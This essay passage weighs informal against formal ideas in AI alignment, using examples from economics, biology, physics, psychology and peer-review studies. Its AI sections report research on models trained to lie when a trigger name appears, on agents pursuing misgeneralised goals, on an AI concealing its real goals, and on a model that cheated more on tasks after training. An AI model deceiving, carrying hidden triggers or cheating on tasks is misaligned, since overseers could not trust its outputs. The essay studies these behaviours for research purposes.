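Demski thinks this order is normal. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he describes an early stage in which plans and objections are both very informal, and a late stage in which both are very formal. If a builder sketches a plan in words and the breaker raises a fiddly technical objection, Demski takes it as a good sign, because it suggests that the breaker finds the plan plausible so far and needs a more formal version to judge it properly. A breaker who considers the whole plan hopeless should, if possible, give a counterexample that shows why. Demski allows for exceptions, since a breaker may sense that a plan is doomed but find only technical faults.

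By this standard, the request for mathematics in the 2022 thread came early. Neither reader had offered a case in which Q Home's idea failed, though it is hard to find a counterexample to an idea that doesn't yet make definite claims.

Demski sees the game as cooperative. The breaker's job is to show that an assumption is implausible by describing a plausible case in which it is false, and to find cases that meet all of the assumptions and still end badly. Unlike ARC, he also allows arguments about probability. Suppose a plan works if at least one of several coins comes up heads, and the breaker objects that they might all come up tails. With ten coins this happens about once in 1,000 times, which may be too often if the result is a catastrophe, but with a billion coins it is too unlikely to worry about.

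Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, complained in the comments that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are considering only a small, contorted set of the possible solutions. His example was an AI that gets a reward for approaching a diamond. A breaker points out that the AI might learn to care about the reward instead of the diamond, and everyone concludes that simple training with rewards can't work. Turner thought people should ask which details of the training would make the AI care about one or the other, and that experiments could reduce much of the uncertainty.

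Demski replied that the builder is free to answer a counterexample in this way, and can test any assumption that is testable. He admitted that he was biased against experiments, because he didn't see how to carry results from today's systems over to much more capable ones. Turner accepted that he had been criticising how he remembered people playing the game, not how it could be played.

Turner and Demski still disagreed about whether a large network would come to model its own training. Turner expected that the first things it learned would be simple and would steer what it learned later. Demski knew of no measure of simplicity that he had good reason to trust to rule out networks that model their training. If he had one, he said, he would consider the problem of an AI that hides its real goals basically solved.

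An experiment at EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on ELK, gives Turner's complaint some support. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that researchers most often try some version of asking a model what it thinks. In 2023 Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained language models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. They then tried to recover the right answer with a probe, a simple statistical tool trained to read a model's internal activity. On a standard measure of how well true and false statements can be told apart, the best probe closed 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than any it had trained on.

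This resembles the builder's first strategy, which was to train on easy questions and hope the training carried over to hard ones. The breaker had refuted that strategy in a single round. It worked fairly well here, but the researchers knew the right answers and the models lied only in a simple way. The breaker's counterexample still holds because it concerns questions that no person can answer. Still, someone who had read only the counterexample might have thought the experiment wasn't worth running.

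### An agent that ran past the coin

Researchers described a similar worry about learned goals in prose and tested it in experiments about three years later. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors argued that a system could do well in training while pursuing the wrong goal, if that goal led to the same behaviour as the right one. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation when the system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal there.

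Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles skilfully.

Suppose the coin is at the end of all 100 training levels. An agent that seeks the coin and one that always goes right both score 100, so training gives the agents no reason to learn to seek the coin. If the coin is somewhere else in three of the levels, and the second agent misses it each time, that agent scores 97. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in random places in just a few per cent of the training levels made the agents ignore it much less often. The breaker's story was therefore correct about ordinary training in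 this game, but the experiment also showed that changing a few levels was a partial remedy, which a story about the worst case would not have revealed.

The mathematics came later, in 2025, when Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues defined goal misgeneralisation formally and compared two aims for training. The usual aim is the highest average score, so a process that stops within 5 points of the best would accept the agent with 97. The other aim is to minimise an agent's worst-case regret, where regret is how far it falls short of the best possible result. The agent that runs right loses everything in a level where the coin is elsewhere, so it fails this test however rare such levels are. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, training that comes close to minimising worst-case regret rules out goal misgeneralisation, while training that comes close to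 the highest average score does not. In their experiments with simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the right goal.

An informal argument identified the danger, and an experiment confirmed it. The theorem then showed why rare levels matter so much and suggested a better remedy than adding more of them.

### Shard theory and the mouse in the maze

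Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope in 2022, also started as prose. Its main claim is that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, so training leaves a system with many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active only in some situations. In the exchange with Demski, Turner gave examples of shards for being near diamonds, making diamonds and playing games. He expected several shards to take part in planning, favouring plans that many of them supported and opposing plans that would exclude all but one.

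Demski doubted the last part and explained why with a small calculation. Suppose an agent is unsure which of two goals is right. Under the first goal, outcome A is worth 1 and outcome B is worth 2. Under the second, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. If the agent gives the first goal a probability of 51%, B has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 1 = 1.51 and A has 1.49. An agent that maximises expected value therefore always chooses B, the outcome the second goal ranks lower. Bargaining between the goals as equals would instead lead to a coin toss between A and B. Demski agreed that bargaining suited shard theory better, but saw no reason to think that networks trained with rewards would bargain by default.

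In 2023 Turner, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined a network that Langosco's team had trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They had invited people to write down predictions before seeing the results, which is a good way to stop people from reinterpreting a loosely worded theory to fit any result.

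The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 at one stage of the network's calculation, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity in these channels. The network therefore seems to have had more than one goal, each depending on the situation, as shard theory predicts. But someone who thought that networks learn a loose collection of habits would have predicted much the same, and the experiment, which used a small network in a simple game, found no bargaining between shards.

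In 2025 Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner tested the central claim more directly. They prompted a language model to cheat on tasks, discarded every answer in which it cheated, and trained it on the remaining honest answers without the prompt. The model then cheated more than before. Its honest answers had included reasoning that dwelt on cheating, and training apparently strengthened that reasoning along with the honesty. This fits the idea that training reinforces the thoughts behind an action as well as the action, though it isn't evidence that those thoughts form anything as organised as a shard.

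### Judging the idea about ordering concepts

In *Informal semantics and Orders*, Q Home named shard theory as a rival and claimed to offer something simpler. The essay is less developed than shard theory, but a reader can judge part of it in the same way. Its account of adjectives is the best part to judge, because linguists have studied adjectives carefully.

English speakers tend to put adjectives in the order opinion, size, shape, age, colour, origin, material, purpose, as in "a lovely big old box". Q Home claimed that this complicated rule comes from merging a few simple preferences, or biases. One bias orders opinion, age, origin and purpose by how specific they are to the object. Another orders size, shape, colour and material from the outside in, starting with a box around the object and ending with the stuff it is made of. A third, "attachment", combines the two lists with some minor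 rules. Q Home concluded that two and a half biases were enough to order all eight categories.

Counting the possible orders shows how much the biases contribute. Eight kinds of adjective can stand in 40,320 orders, and fixing the order within each list of four leaves 70. The minor rules, which put opinion before size, age before colour, origin before material, and purpose last, reduce these to nine. Q Home adds that origin must belong to a layer of the object and not to a box around it, which removes one or three more, depending on whether shape counts as a layer. The account still allows both "big old box" and "old big box", so the rule for merging the lists is unfinished even where Q Home already knew the right answer.

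In a rival explanation, the linguist Gregory Scontras and his colleagues attribute English adjective order to subjectivity. Scontras, Degen and Goodman (2019) report in *On the grammatical source of adjective ordering preferences* that subjectivity is the best predictor of the order, with less subjective adjectives closer to the noun. People disagree more about whether a box is big than about whether it is blue, so they prefer "big blue box". Scontras (2026) explains this preference by how listeners work out what the speaker means, starting from the noun. If three boxes out of ten are blue, a listener who applies "blue" first has only three left whose size could cause a misunderstanding, while one who applies "big" first has to judge all ten. In hundreds of thousands of simulated conversations, communication was more successful when the less subjective adjective was closer to the noun.

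This account replaces Q Home's two and a half biases with one and gives a reason for it. *Incremental semantic restriction and subjectivity–based adjective ordering* also predicts no pressure towards this order where adjectives don't narrow down the noun one after another. Joining the adjectives with "and" is one way to look for such a case. If people insisted just as strongly on one order there, that would count against the explanation.

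Evidence against Q Home's account is harder to find. A commenter in the 2022 thread asked how it would deal with other languages using different orders. Q Home answered that the example wasn't meant to be a falsifiable model, and that another order would be explained the same way, with different biases. Q Home also recalled reading that the order isn't unique to English.

The first part of this answer concedes too much. If any order can have its own biases, then finding biases that fit the English order is no evidence that they produced it, because someone with enough imagination could do the same for a random order. The second part is right, and Q Home could have developed it further. Linguists have found the same preferences in many unrelated languages. Where adjectives follow the noun, the order is usually the mirror image of the English one, as if people said "box blue big". Q Home's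 second bias predicts this, because an onion has the same layers from either side. The commenter's question therefore provided a test that the idea passes, but the subjectivity account passes it too.

Q Home could make the idea easier to test without adding any mathematics. Someone could prepare ten orders of the eight kinds of adjective, one from a real language and nine shuffled, replacing the name of a kind with an invented word only where the name would give the answer away. Q Home would have to state the biases first, then pick the real order. A guess would be right one time in ten, so a few correct picks in a row would be impressive. A short questionnaire could also test the essay's claim that moving an adjective changes its meaning, so that "old bad wolf" suggests a wolf that is bad by nature more than "bad old wolf" does.

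The essay's observation about adjectives is reasonable, but a better explanation already covers it. The essay offers no evidence for its much larger claim that one simple rule for merging biases produces human values. The maze network would be a good place to test that claim, because it has two known biases, towards the cheese and towards the corner, and anyone can count its choices. Q Home could propose a rule for merging the two and check whether it predicts where the mouse goes in untried mazes.

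## What happened in other sciences that demanded formal models

AI alignment is too young for anyone to know which of its informal ideas people were wrong to ignore, but economics has a longer record. In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, Paul Krugman writes that economists in the 1940s and 1950s had a persuasive theory of why some countries stay poor, but couldn't put it into equations. In his account, the theory influenced governments, faded from the profession because it lacked a model, and came back in the 1980s after economists learned how to build one.

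### A factory that pays only if others are built

In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined moving 20,000 workers from the land into a large shoe factory. They would earn more but spend little of it on shoes, so the factory would probably lose money. If many industries built factories at the same time, their workers would buy each other's goods, and all the factories might make a profit. Economists call this the big push. According to *Paul Rosenstein Rodan and the Birth of Development Economics*, the idea soon became part of postwar orthodoxy, so economists had accepted it without a full model.

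In an invented example, a country makes many goods and has 100 workers for each. A worker at home makes one unit and earns 1 by selling it. A factory needs 20 workers to keep it running, but each additional worker makes two units. Factory workers want a wage of 1.5, and the factory can't charge more than 1 per unit because people would then buy from home producers.

| | One factory alone | A factory for every good |
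|---|---|---|
| Units each factory sells | 100 | 160 |
| Workers | 70 | 100 |
| Wages | 105 | 150 |
| Profit | −5 | 10 |

A lone factory sells only 100 units because its customers are no richer than before. When every good has a factory, people earn enough to buy 160 units of each.

The result depends on the wage. Below about 1.43, even a lone factory makes a profit, and above 1.6 the factories lose money even if they all open together. The country can either stay poor or industrialise only if the wage is between these two values. Krugman thinks prose had hidden this by making the big push sound like something that must be true. A model shows that it is only possible, so people have a reason to check it by measuring.

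### Why nobody supplied the model

The theory depends on economies of scale, which let a large factory produce more cheaply than a small one. They also tend to leave an industry with a few large firms that can set their own prices. Until about 1975, economists had no general way to model an economy made up of such firms. Some development economists got as close to a model as they could, but Albert Hirschman and Gunnar Myrdal gave up and eventually opposed formalising their ideas on principle.

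Krugman doesn't think they lacked the ability to build formal models, since Hirschman had already contributed to the formal theory of devaluation. He counts Hirschman among the people who know reality well enough to feel that a model loses more than it gains, though he admits he has read little of Hirschman's work beyond *The Strategy of Economic Development*.

Other economists then lost interest. Krugman writes that after 1960, they would have asked of a paper like Rosenstein-Rodan's why nobody built a smaller factory. If the author had answered that small factories were inefficient, they would have replied that nobody could model that, so the paper made no sense. By the 1970s, when Krugman was a student, the theory seemed meaningless rather than wrong. Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus farm labour did much better. Krugman attributes this to Lewis having left out economies of scale, which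 let other economists model his theory with the tools they had.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, avoided the problem by assuming that only one firm per good can build a factory, and that competition from home producers keeps its price down, as in the example above. They also found that the simplest version of the story doesn't work. Suppose a factory needs 60 workers just to keep it running, and everyone earns 1 wherever they work. A lone factory then needs 110 workers to make 100 units, and loses 10. If every good has a factory, each makes only 80 units with its 100 workers, and loses 20. The loss is larger because each failing factory makes people poorer, which shrinks the market for the others.

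A big push is possible only if a factory that loses money still helps other factories. It might pay higher wages, shift people's income to a later year when other factories will have goods to sell, or share the cost of a railway. Murphy and colleagues remark that much of the early literature had stated these conditions too loosely. But Rosenstein-Rodan himself had specified that the shoemakers would earn substantially more than before, which is one of the assumptions that make a big push possible.

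### Two lessons from the same history

Krugman compares the episode to the history of European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps got the coastline wrong but filled the interior with places that travellers had described. Some were real, such as Timbuktu and the River Niger, while others were supposedly inhabited by men with mouths in their stomachs. Mapmakers later accepted only what reliable people had measured with instruments. By the eighteenth century the coast was accurate, but the interior was empty because mapmakers had removed real cities and rivers along with the monsters. Explorers restored the real places in the nineteenth century.

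Krugman thinks economists were basically right to insist on models, although they are too quick to dismiss ideas without one. In his view, an idea soon loses its influence if nobody puts it in a form that others can reproduce and teach. He regrets that good ideas were neglected for a generation, particularly because his own version of the 1989 model takes only three pages and two equations and could apparently have been written in 1955. But he suspects that progress inevitably involves a temporary loss of knowledge.

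He also uses "model" for things other than equations. One of his examples is a dishpan of water that the meteorologist Dave Fultz heated at the rim and rotated slowly. The water formed currents much like the trade winds and the jet stream, which showed that the main patterns of weather don't depend on mountains or oceans. By this standard, the three villagers and their well are already a model of an idea about values, and Q Home could have supplied one without learning new mathematics.

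Stiglitz (1993), in *Comment on "Toward a Counter-Counterrevolution in Development Theory," by Krugman*, disputes most of this history. He argues that the theory never died and only looked dead from Krugman's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Economists at Cambridge and Stanford had kept working on economies of scale and had published formal models in the 1960s, so a lack of models can't explain any decline. He thinks the growing popularity of free-market ideas explains it better. He adds that being able to model something "proves almost nothing", though he values models for making debates shorter and questions more precise.

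He also doubts that a model would have saved the big push in 1943, because a factory that can export doesn't need customers at home. Nobody could have settled this point from the equations. Murphy and colleagues had anticipated the objection with data on fast-growing economies from the early 1950s to the early 1970s. In those with more than 20 million people, growing demand at home accounted for 72% to 74% of the growth in industrial output. Even in South Korea, which exported a great deal, the figure was 53%. These figures show where factories sold their goods, but not whether they could have sold more abroad if customers at home had been poorer.

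If Stiglitz is right that economists turned away from the theory for other reasons, the case provides little evidence about the harm of demanding mathematics. On Krugman's account, the demand delayed the field by about 30 years, and formalising the idea ended the delay. Neither account supports the view that nobody could judge the big push before 1989.

### Natural selection before population genetics

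Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) contained little mathematics, and some of it was wrong. He calculated that one pair of elephants could have 15 million living descendants after 500 years. Readers challenged the figure, and he changed it to nearly 19 million after about 750 years. The error hardly affected his case for evolution, which rested on observations. Pigeon breeders had produced very different birds from one wild species, animals on islands resembled those on the nearest mainland, and fossils resembled the living animals of the same region. Other naturalists could check these facts, and within about 20 years most of them accepted that species had evolved.

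They were much less sure that natural selection was the main cause. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that if children are a blend of their parents, a rare advantage is halved in each generation. After ten generations less than a thousandth of it would be left, and selection would have almost no variation to act on. Darwin took this seriously and never found a good answer.

The answer was that inheritance comes in units that don't blend. Gregor Mendel had published the evidence in 1866, in a paper full of numerical ratios, but almost nobody noticed it until 1900. Darwin could argue that small advantages add up, but he couldn't show how quickly. In the 1920s and 1930s, Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright worked out mathematically how selection acts on inherited units. In the simplest case, a variety that leaves 1% more offspring than its rival grows from 1% of a population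 to 99% in about 920 generations.

Biologists accepted Darwin's idea of common descent on informal evidence, but many doubted natural selection until they had both Mendelian genetics and a mathematical model of selection. Their doubts were reasonable, given what they knew about inheritance at the time.

### Faraday and the mathematicians

Michael Faraday, who had little schooling and knew almost no mathematics, thought that lines of force fill the space around a magnet. Iron filings scattered on paper over a magnet settle along these lines. Mathematicians instead calculated forces that act directly across a distance, and their results were very accurate.

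The Cambridge scholar William Whewell judged Faraday's idea of lines of force twice. In the 1858 edition of his history of science, he argued that the way electricity spreads over a conductor is a very complex mathematical problem, so no "merely popular way of regarding the result" could show that the established theory failed to explain it. He also called Faraday's alternative vague. But in a letter to Faraday of 12 February 1855, he had judged the lines by how well they represented the facts. For ordinary magnets, he thought an older theory of two magnetic fluids did just as well. For electric currents, and for substances that magnets repel, he knew of no other coherent way to represent the facts. He asked Faraday for more diagrams and experiments, and didn't mention equations.

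James Clerk Maxwell supplied the equations in *On Faraday's Lines of Force*, which he read in Cambridge in 1855 and 1856. After receiving the paper, Faraday told Maxwell on 25 March 1857 that he had at first been "almost frightened" to see so much mathematics applied to the subject, and then surprised that it "stood it so well". Another reader, Benjamin Cheverton, complained in a letter to Faraday on 21 June 1857 that Maxwell had "not attempted philosophy". Maxwell had calculated with an imaginary fluid, which left open whether anything physical was happening in the space around a magnet, the part of the idea Faraday cared about most.

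Part of Faraday's idea was already quantitative. Suppose 100 lines from a small body pass through a window one metre away. At two metres the lines have spread over four times the area, so only 25 pass through a window of the same size. This is the law that a force falls with the square of the distance. Maxwell later wrote that Faraday's method was mathematical, though Faraday hadn't used the usual symbols. In Compliance, a magazine for engineers, reprints the passage.

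In their letters, both men asked for clearer language. Maxwell wrote on 9 November 1857 that Faraday was, as far as he knew, the first person to really believe that bodies act on each other by putting the space between them under strain. He also complained that people used "force" in two senses, and proposed calling one of them, the power to do work, "energy". Faraday replied on 13 November 1857 that he was probably to blame for a "vague use of expressive words", and asked whether mathematicians could also state their results in ordinary language, so that people like him could test them by experiment.

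In his letter, Maxwell didn't treat the mathematics as proof that Faraday's lines of force existed. He thought that for gravity, the lines and the older theory differed only in form, and that tests would have to answer deeper questions, such as whether gravity takes time to act. For electricity, Faraday's picture guided Maxwell to later equations, which implied that electromagnetic waves should travel at the speed of light. This gave experimenters something specific to look for, and Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in the late 1880s.

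### Whether values have anything like iron filings

Naturalists and physicists could judge these ideas without mathematics because they had many facts that didn't depend on the theory. Someone who rejected Faraday's theory would still see iron filings line up around a magnet.

Some ideas about values can use evidence of this kind. Whether a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to an action is a question about how learning works, and people have tested it on mazes and language models. For ideas about what an AI ought to do, the evidence is people's judgements about particular cases, which is weaker. A single judgement that nearly everyone shares, such as the one about the drugged population, is enough to reject a definition. But where people disagree, as they do about counting votes or adding up scores in the village, observing the villagers further would not settle the disagreement.

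An informal idea about values can fail as clearly as a scientific one, but it can't gain support in the same way. Darwin's readers could count it in his theory's favour that it explained pigeons, islands and fossils. A theory of values that agrees with a thousand moral judgements may only reproduce the habits of the people who made those judgements, and formalising the theory wouldn't remove this difficulty.

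### Psychology's argument about formal theory

Psychologists are now having a similar argument. Most of their theories are verbal, and critics have complained for decades that these theories don't build on each other. *An Automata-Based Method to Formalize Psychological Theories* (2025) repeats an old joke that psychologists treat theories like toothbrushes, because no self-respecting person wants to use anyone else's. It also cites the argument that verbal theories are hard for researchers to develop together, since each reader can interpret the words differently.

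The paper's example is Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman's theory of stress, in which a person judges whether an event is a threat and whether they can cope with it. Anyone who turns the theory into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them, has to decide whether a person can judge their ability to cope before deciding that there is a threat. Someone who reads the theory in prose may never ask this. The paper calls for methods that let a computer check what follows from a theory and whether two theories are compatible.

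*Theoretical Note* (2025), on research into people's attitudes, argues that much of what social psychologists call theory wouldn't count as theory in physics or engineering. It calls formal modelling an "unsung heroine" of the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings in psychology don't hold up when other researchers repeat the studies.

Panic attacks show what modelling can change. A popular theory holds that a person notices their heart racing, takes it as a sign of danger and becomes frightened, which makes their heart race faster. If each round of this loop raises the fear by 20%, the fear is 38 times as strong after 20 rounds and keeps growing. If each round lowers it by 20%, it fades to about 1% and there is no attack. Neither result looks like a real panic attack, which builds up within minutes and then passes. The usual short statement of the theory explains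 why panic starts, but not why it stops. When Donald Robinaugh and colleagues turned the theory into a computer model in 2019, they included a slower process by which the body calms itself.

Other psychologists think the demand for formal models comes too early. Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann argued in 2021 that psychology has too few well-established facts to constrain its theories, and that researchers often don't know whether their questionnaires measure what they are supposed to. An equation relating "stress" to "coping" doesn't help much if nobody can measure either. This objection applies even more strongly to values, which alignment researchers often measure without defining, as Smart and colleagues found.

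Linguists have had the same dispute about Minimalism, a research programme that Noam Chomsky began. *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025) criticises its lack of formalisation, and agrees with another linguist that vagueness can make readers feel they understand more and so make a theory seem to explain more. It also addresses the worries that researchers who formalise will let data and benchmarks dictate their theories, and that many linguists lack the technical training. But most participants in that debate believed that language is a computational system and can be formalised completely, while people who argue about values have no such shared belief about their subject.

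Language models may soon do much of the technical work of turning written theories into programs. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) is a randomised study of whether a theory's format affects the resulting program. If two layouts of the same theory lead to different programs, either the theory left something unspecified or the model misread it. An author could easily test for this by asking for several programs and looking at where they differ.

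### The cases nobody remembers

Historical cases like these are a biased sample. People remember the big push because someone revived it, and Faraday because he was right. Informal ideas that economists ignored in 1960 and nobody revived have left little record, however good they were. So have the bad ideas that editors rightly rejected, which were probably much more common.

Suppose a profession ignores 100 ideas because they lack mathematics, and ten of them are good. Someone later formalises two of the good ones and becomes famous for it. A historian finds only those two and concludes that the rule was foolish. The historian might have found the same two if 60 of the 100 had been good. The remembered cases show that the rule sometimes rejects good ideas, but they don't show how often it did so or how much time it saved.

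Krugman runs into this problem at the end of his essay. He advises economists who build models to look for valuable ideas among people who don't, then adds, "Strangely, though, I can't think of any." He seems to mean it partly as a joke. But an economist who reads mostly formal work couldn't think of any even if there were hundreds.

A fairer test would start with a complete list, such as every proposal that a journal or forum received in one year, including those it rejected. Ten years later, several people who didn't know the original decisions could judge the proposals again. Forums that keep their rejected posts could do this for proposals about values, although the judges would need some way to recognise good ideas.

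## What studies show about how well readers judge equations and untested ideas

People who judge a proposal may react to its appearance as well as its claims. Researchers have tested this by adding equations to a text and by counting how often scientists cite papers with many equations. Others have asked experts to rate research ideas before and after somebody tried them.

### A nonsense equation

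Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science, and suspected that his new colleagues sometimes used mathematics to make papers look impressive. To test whether this works, he went online and recruited 200 American adults who said they had a postgraduate degree. He paid each person 50 cents to read the abstracts of two published papers and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications.

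In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence referred to a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation, both adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

Eriksson subtracted each reader's rating of the unchanged abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. Suppose readers would normally rate the abstract about islanders 60 and the one about job applicants 70, and an equation adds 5 points. Readers who see the equation in the first abstract give ratings of 65 and 70, a difference of −5. Readers who see it in the second give 60 and 75, a difference of 15. The average of these differences is 5, so the original gap between the abstracts cancels out.

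| Field of degree | Readers | Average advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Eriksson predicted that the equation would impress people from the humanities and social sciences but not those from mathematics, science and technology. The result for medicine is weak evidence, because with 16 readers chance could easily move the average by 8 points. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100.

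Eriksson notes that something other than mathematical training may have protected the first group. Readers of the extra sentence were also told that the researchers had built a model, so some may have given credit for the additional work instead of the equation. A third version with an equally irrelevant sentence in plain words would have distinguished between these explanations. In a similar 2008 experiment, Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. The addition made the explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

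If these results also apply to proposals about values, requiring mathematics works worst when readers can't follow it, because they may rate a proposal more highly for meaningless notation. Readers with the right training are less likely to make this mistake, but they also need the requirement less, since they can ask what the symbols stand for.

In 2018 the machine-learning researchers Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained of "mathiness" in their own field, using the economist Paul Romer's word to mean mathematics that impresses or confuses readers instead of clarifying. They recalled an experienced colleague's advice that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers take equations as a sign of technical depth. One of their examples was the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It included a theorem that covered only easier problems than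 those the method was mainly for, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. People went on using Adam because it worked, which suggests that the theorem had never been the reason to trust it.

### Why equation-heavy papers get fewer citations

Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations per page in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. They also looked up how often other authors had cited each paper by May 2011. Each additional equation per page went with 22% fewer citations, or 28% fewer when they counted only equations in the main text. Equations in an appendix made no difference.

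The loss came mainly from non-theoretical papers, whose citations fell by 35% for each additional equation per page in the cited paper's main text. Theoretical papers did not cite equation-heavy papers less often, and they cited long ones somewhat more often. Fawcett and Higginson distinguished the two kinds of citing paper by searching titles and abstracts for the word "model". When they checked 200 papers by hand, they found that this method had classified 84.5% correctly.

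The percentages are less exact than they look, because the statistical model lets the effect of equations vary with a paper's length. Judging by the published coefficients, the 22% loss strictly applies to a paper with no pages. Each page multiplies the estimate by about 1.02, so the factor for a ten-page paper is about 0.78 × 1.02¹⁰ = 0.95, a loss of only 5%. The same calculation for citations from non-theoretical papers, counting all equations, gives a loss of about 19%, so that part of the finding holds up better.

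Other biologists soon objected. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, reanalysed the data and found that they fitted better when the effect of equations on citations could differ between journals. In *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory than *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, citations seemed to increase with equations. He also suggested that biologists might be less interested in theory, which could be sensible because most new theories are wrong. Papers with many equations are usually theoretical, so citation counts can't show whether the equations or the theory put readers off.

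Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, argued that papers with equations might be unintelligible without them and get no more citations. He also doubted that citations measure understanding. The paper that introduced BLAST, a tool for searching genetic sequences, had 32,000 citations, yet people commonly confused the statistic BLAST reports with a different one.

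Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, blamed the readers. They also criticised their own model of immunity to malaria, which they had described entirely in analogies and hadn't managed to formalise. They called it "essentially useless as a source of further scientific development". Krugman said much the same about the big push. But an idea that is hard to build on can still be judged, as Chitnis and Smith judged theirs.

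They also warned against moving equations to an appendix, where reviewers are less likely to check them. Fawcett and Higginson had suggested this as the quickest remedy, but they preferred adding text between the equations to explain the biological assumptions. The title of their reply to the letters calls for more explanation, not fewer equations.

The argument then spread to physics, where readers are trained in mathematics. Jonathan Kollmer, Thorsten Pöschel and Jason Gallas plotted equations against citations for papers in *Physical Review Letters* and saw no relationship. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, analysed the same data statistically and found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. They estimated that 45 moderately cited papers would have gained 17% more citations with half the density of equations. That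 estimate assumes that equations cause papers to be cited less, which was the point in dispute. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), in *Reply to Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, answered that such trends are too unreliable to show that mathematics is responsible. A critic quoted by Physics World offered a simpler explanation, that theoretical and experimental fields differ in size, and said that statistics alone couldn't settle the question.

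Eriksson's result is better evidence of cause and effect, because he chose at random which abstract got the equation. The two findings are compatible, since a reader can admire an equation in an abstract and still not use the paper. One reader of Armstrong's formal account of human values similarly thanked him for the effort but gave up partway through.

### Rating ideas before and after someone tries them

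Experts may also find it hard to judge a clear idea that nobody has tried. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas for research on language models. Human experts had written 19 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older AI model, had written 24. Experts had already rated the written proposals for all 43 ideas.

Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each of them one idea, chosen at random from the topics they preferred. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Finally, 58 expert reviewers rated the papers without knowing whether a person or a model had come up with the idea. The average ratings, out of 10, were:

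| | Human ideas: before | After | AI ideas: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

As proposals, the AI ideas were clearly ahead on every measure. Once carried out, they were slightly behind, though with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger drop for AI ideas.

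The average rating for human ideas could stay stable even if experts misjudged individual ideas. If two ideas start at 6 and 4 and end at 4 and 6, the average is 5 both times. For individual ideas, the first rating was mostly a weak predictor of the second. Among the AI ideas, the more exciting ones on paper even tended to be less exciting after someone tried them.

The reviewers' comments help explain this. People reading a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the result was hard to predict, but that successful experiments would make a solid paper. People reading the finished papers could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons with rival methods and heavy use of computing power, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. In six projects, the AI had proposed ratings by human volunteers, but the researcher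 used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. Leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusions.

All the ideas were about prompting language models, and each had to be feasible within three months, so the results may not apply to larger projects. Of the 66 people who signed up, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. One of the 23 had received an idea so vague that part of the method had to be invented, and Si and colleagues removed that idea from the study.

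That one case is a good reason to ask authors to be precise. But the other proposals were precise enough for researchers to turn them into working experiments without changing the method, and experts still couldn't tell which would turn out well. More precise wording would not have supplied the missing results. Readers of a proposal about what an AI ought to value are usually in the same position as the first reviewers, who had no results to look at, and often no experiment will ever give them the kind of results the second group had.

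### How often reviewers agree

Some of the mismatch between the two sets of ratings must come from the reviewers, because experts disagree even about finished papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2021 the committees disagreed about 23% of 882 papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both committees had accepted 23% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35% of them. The reviewing was therefore better than chance, but acceptance was still largely a matter of luck for papers near the borderline.

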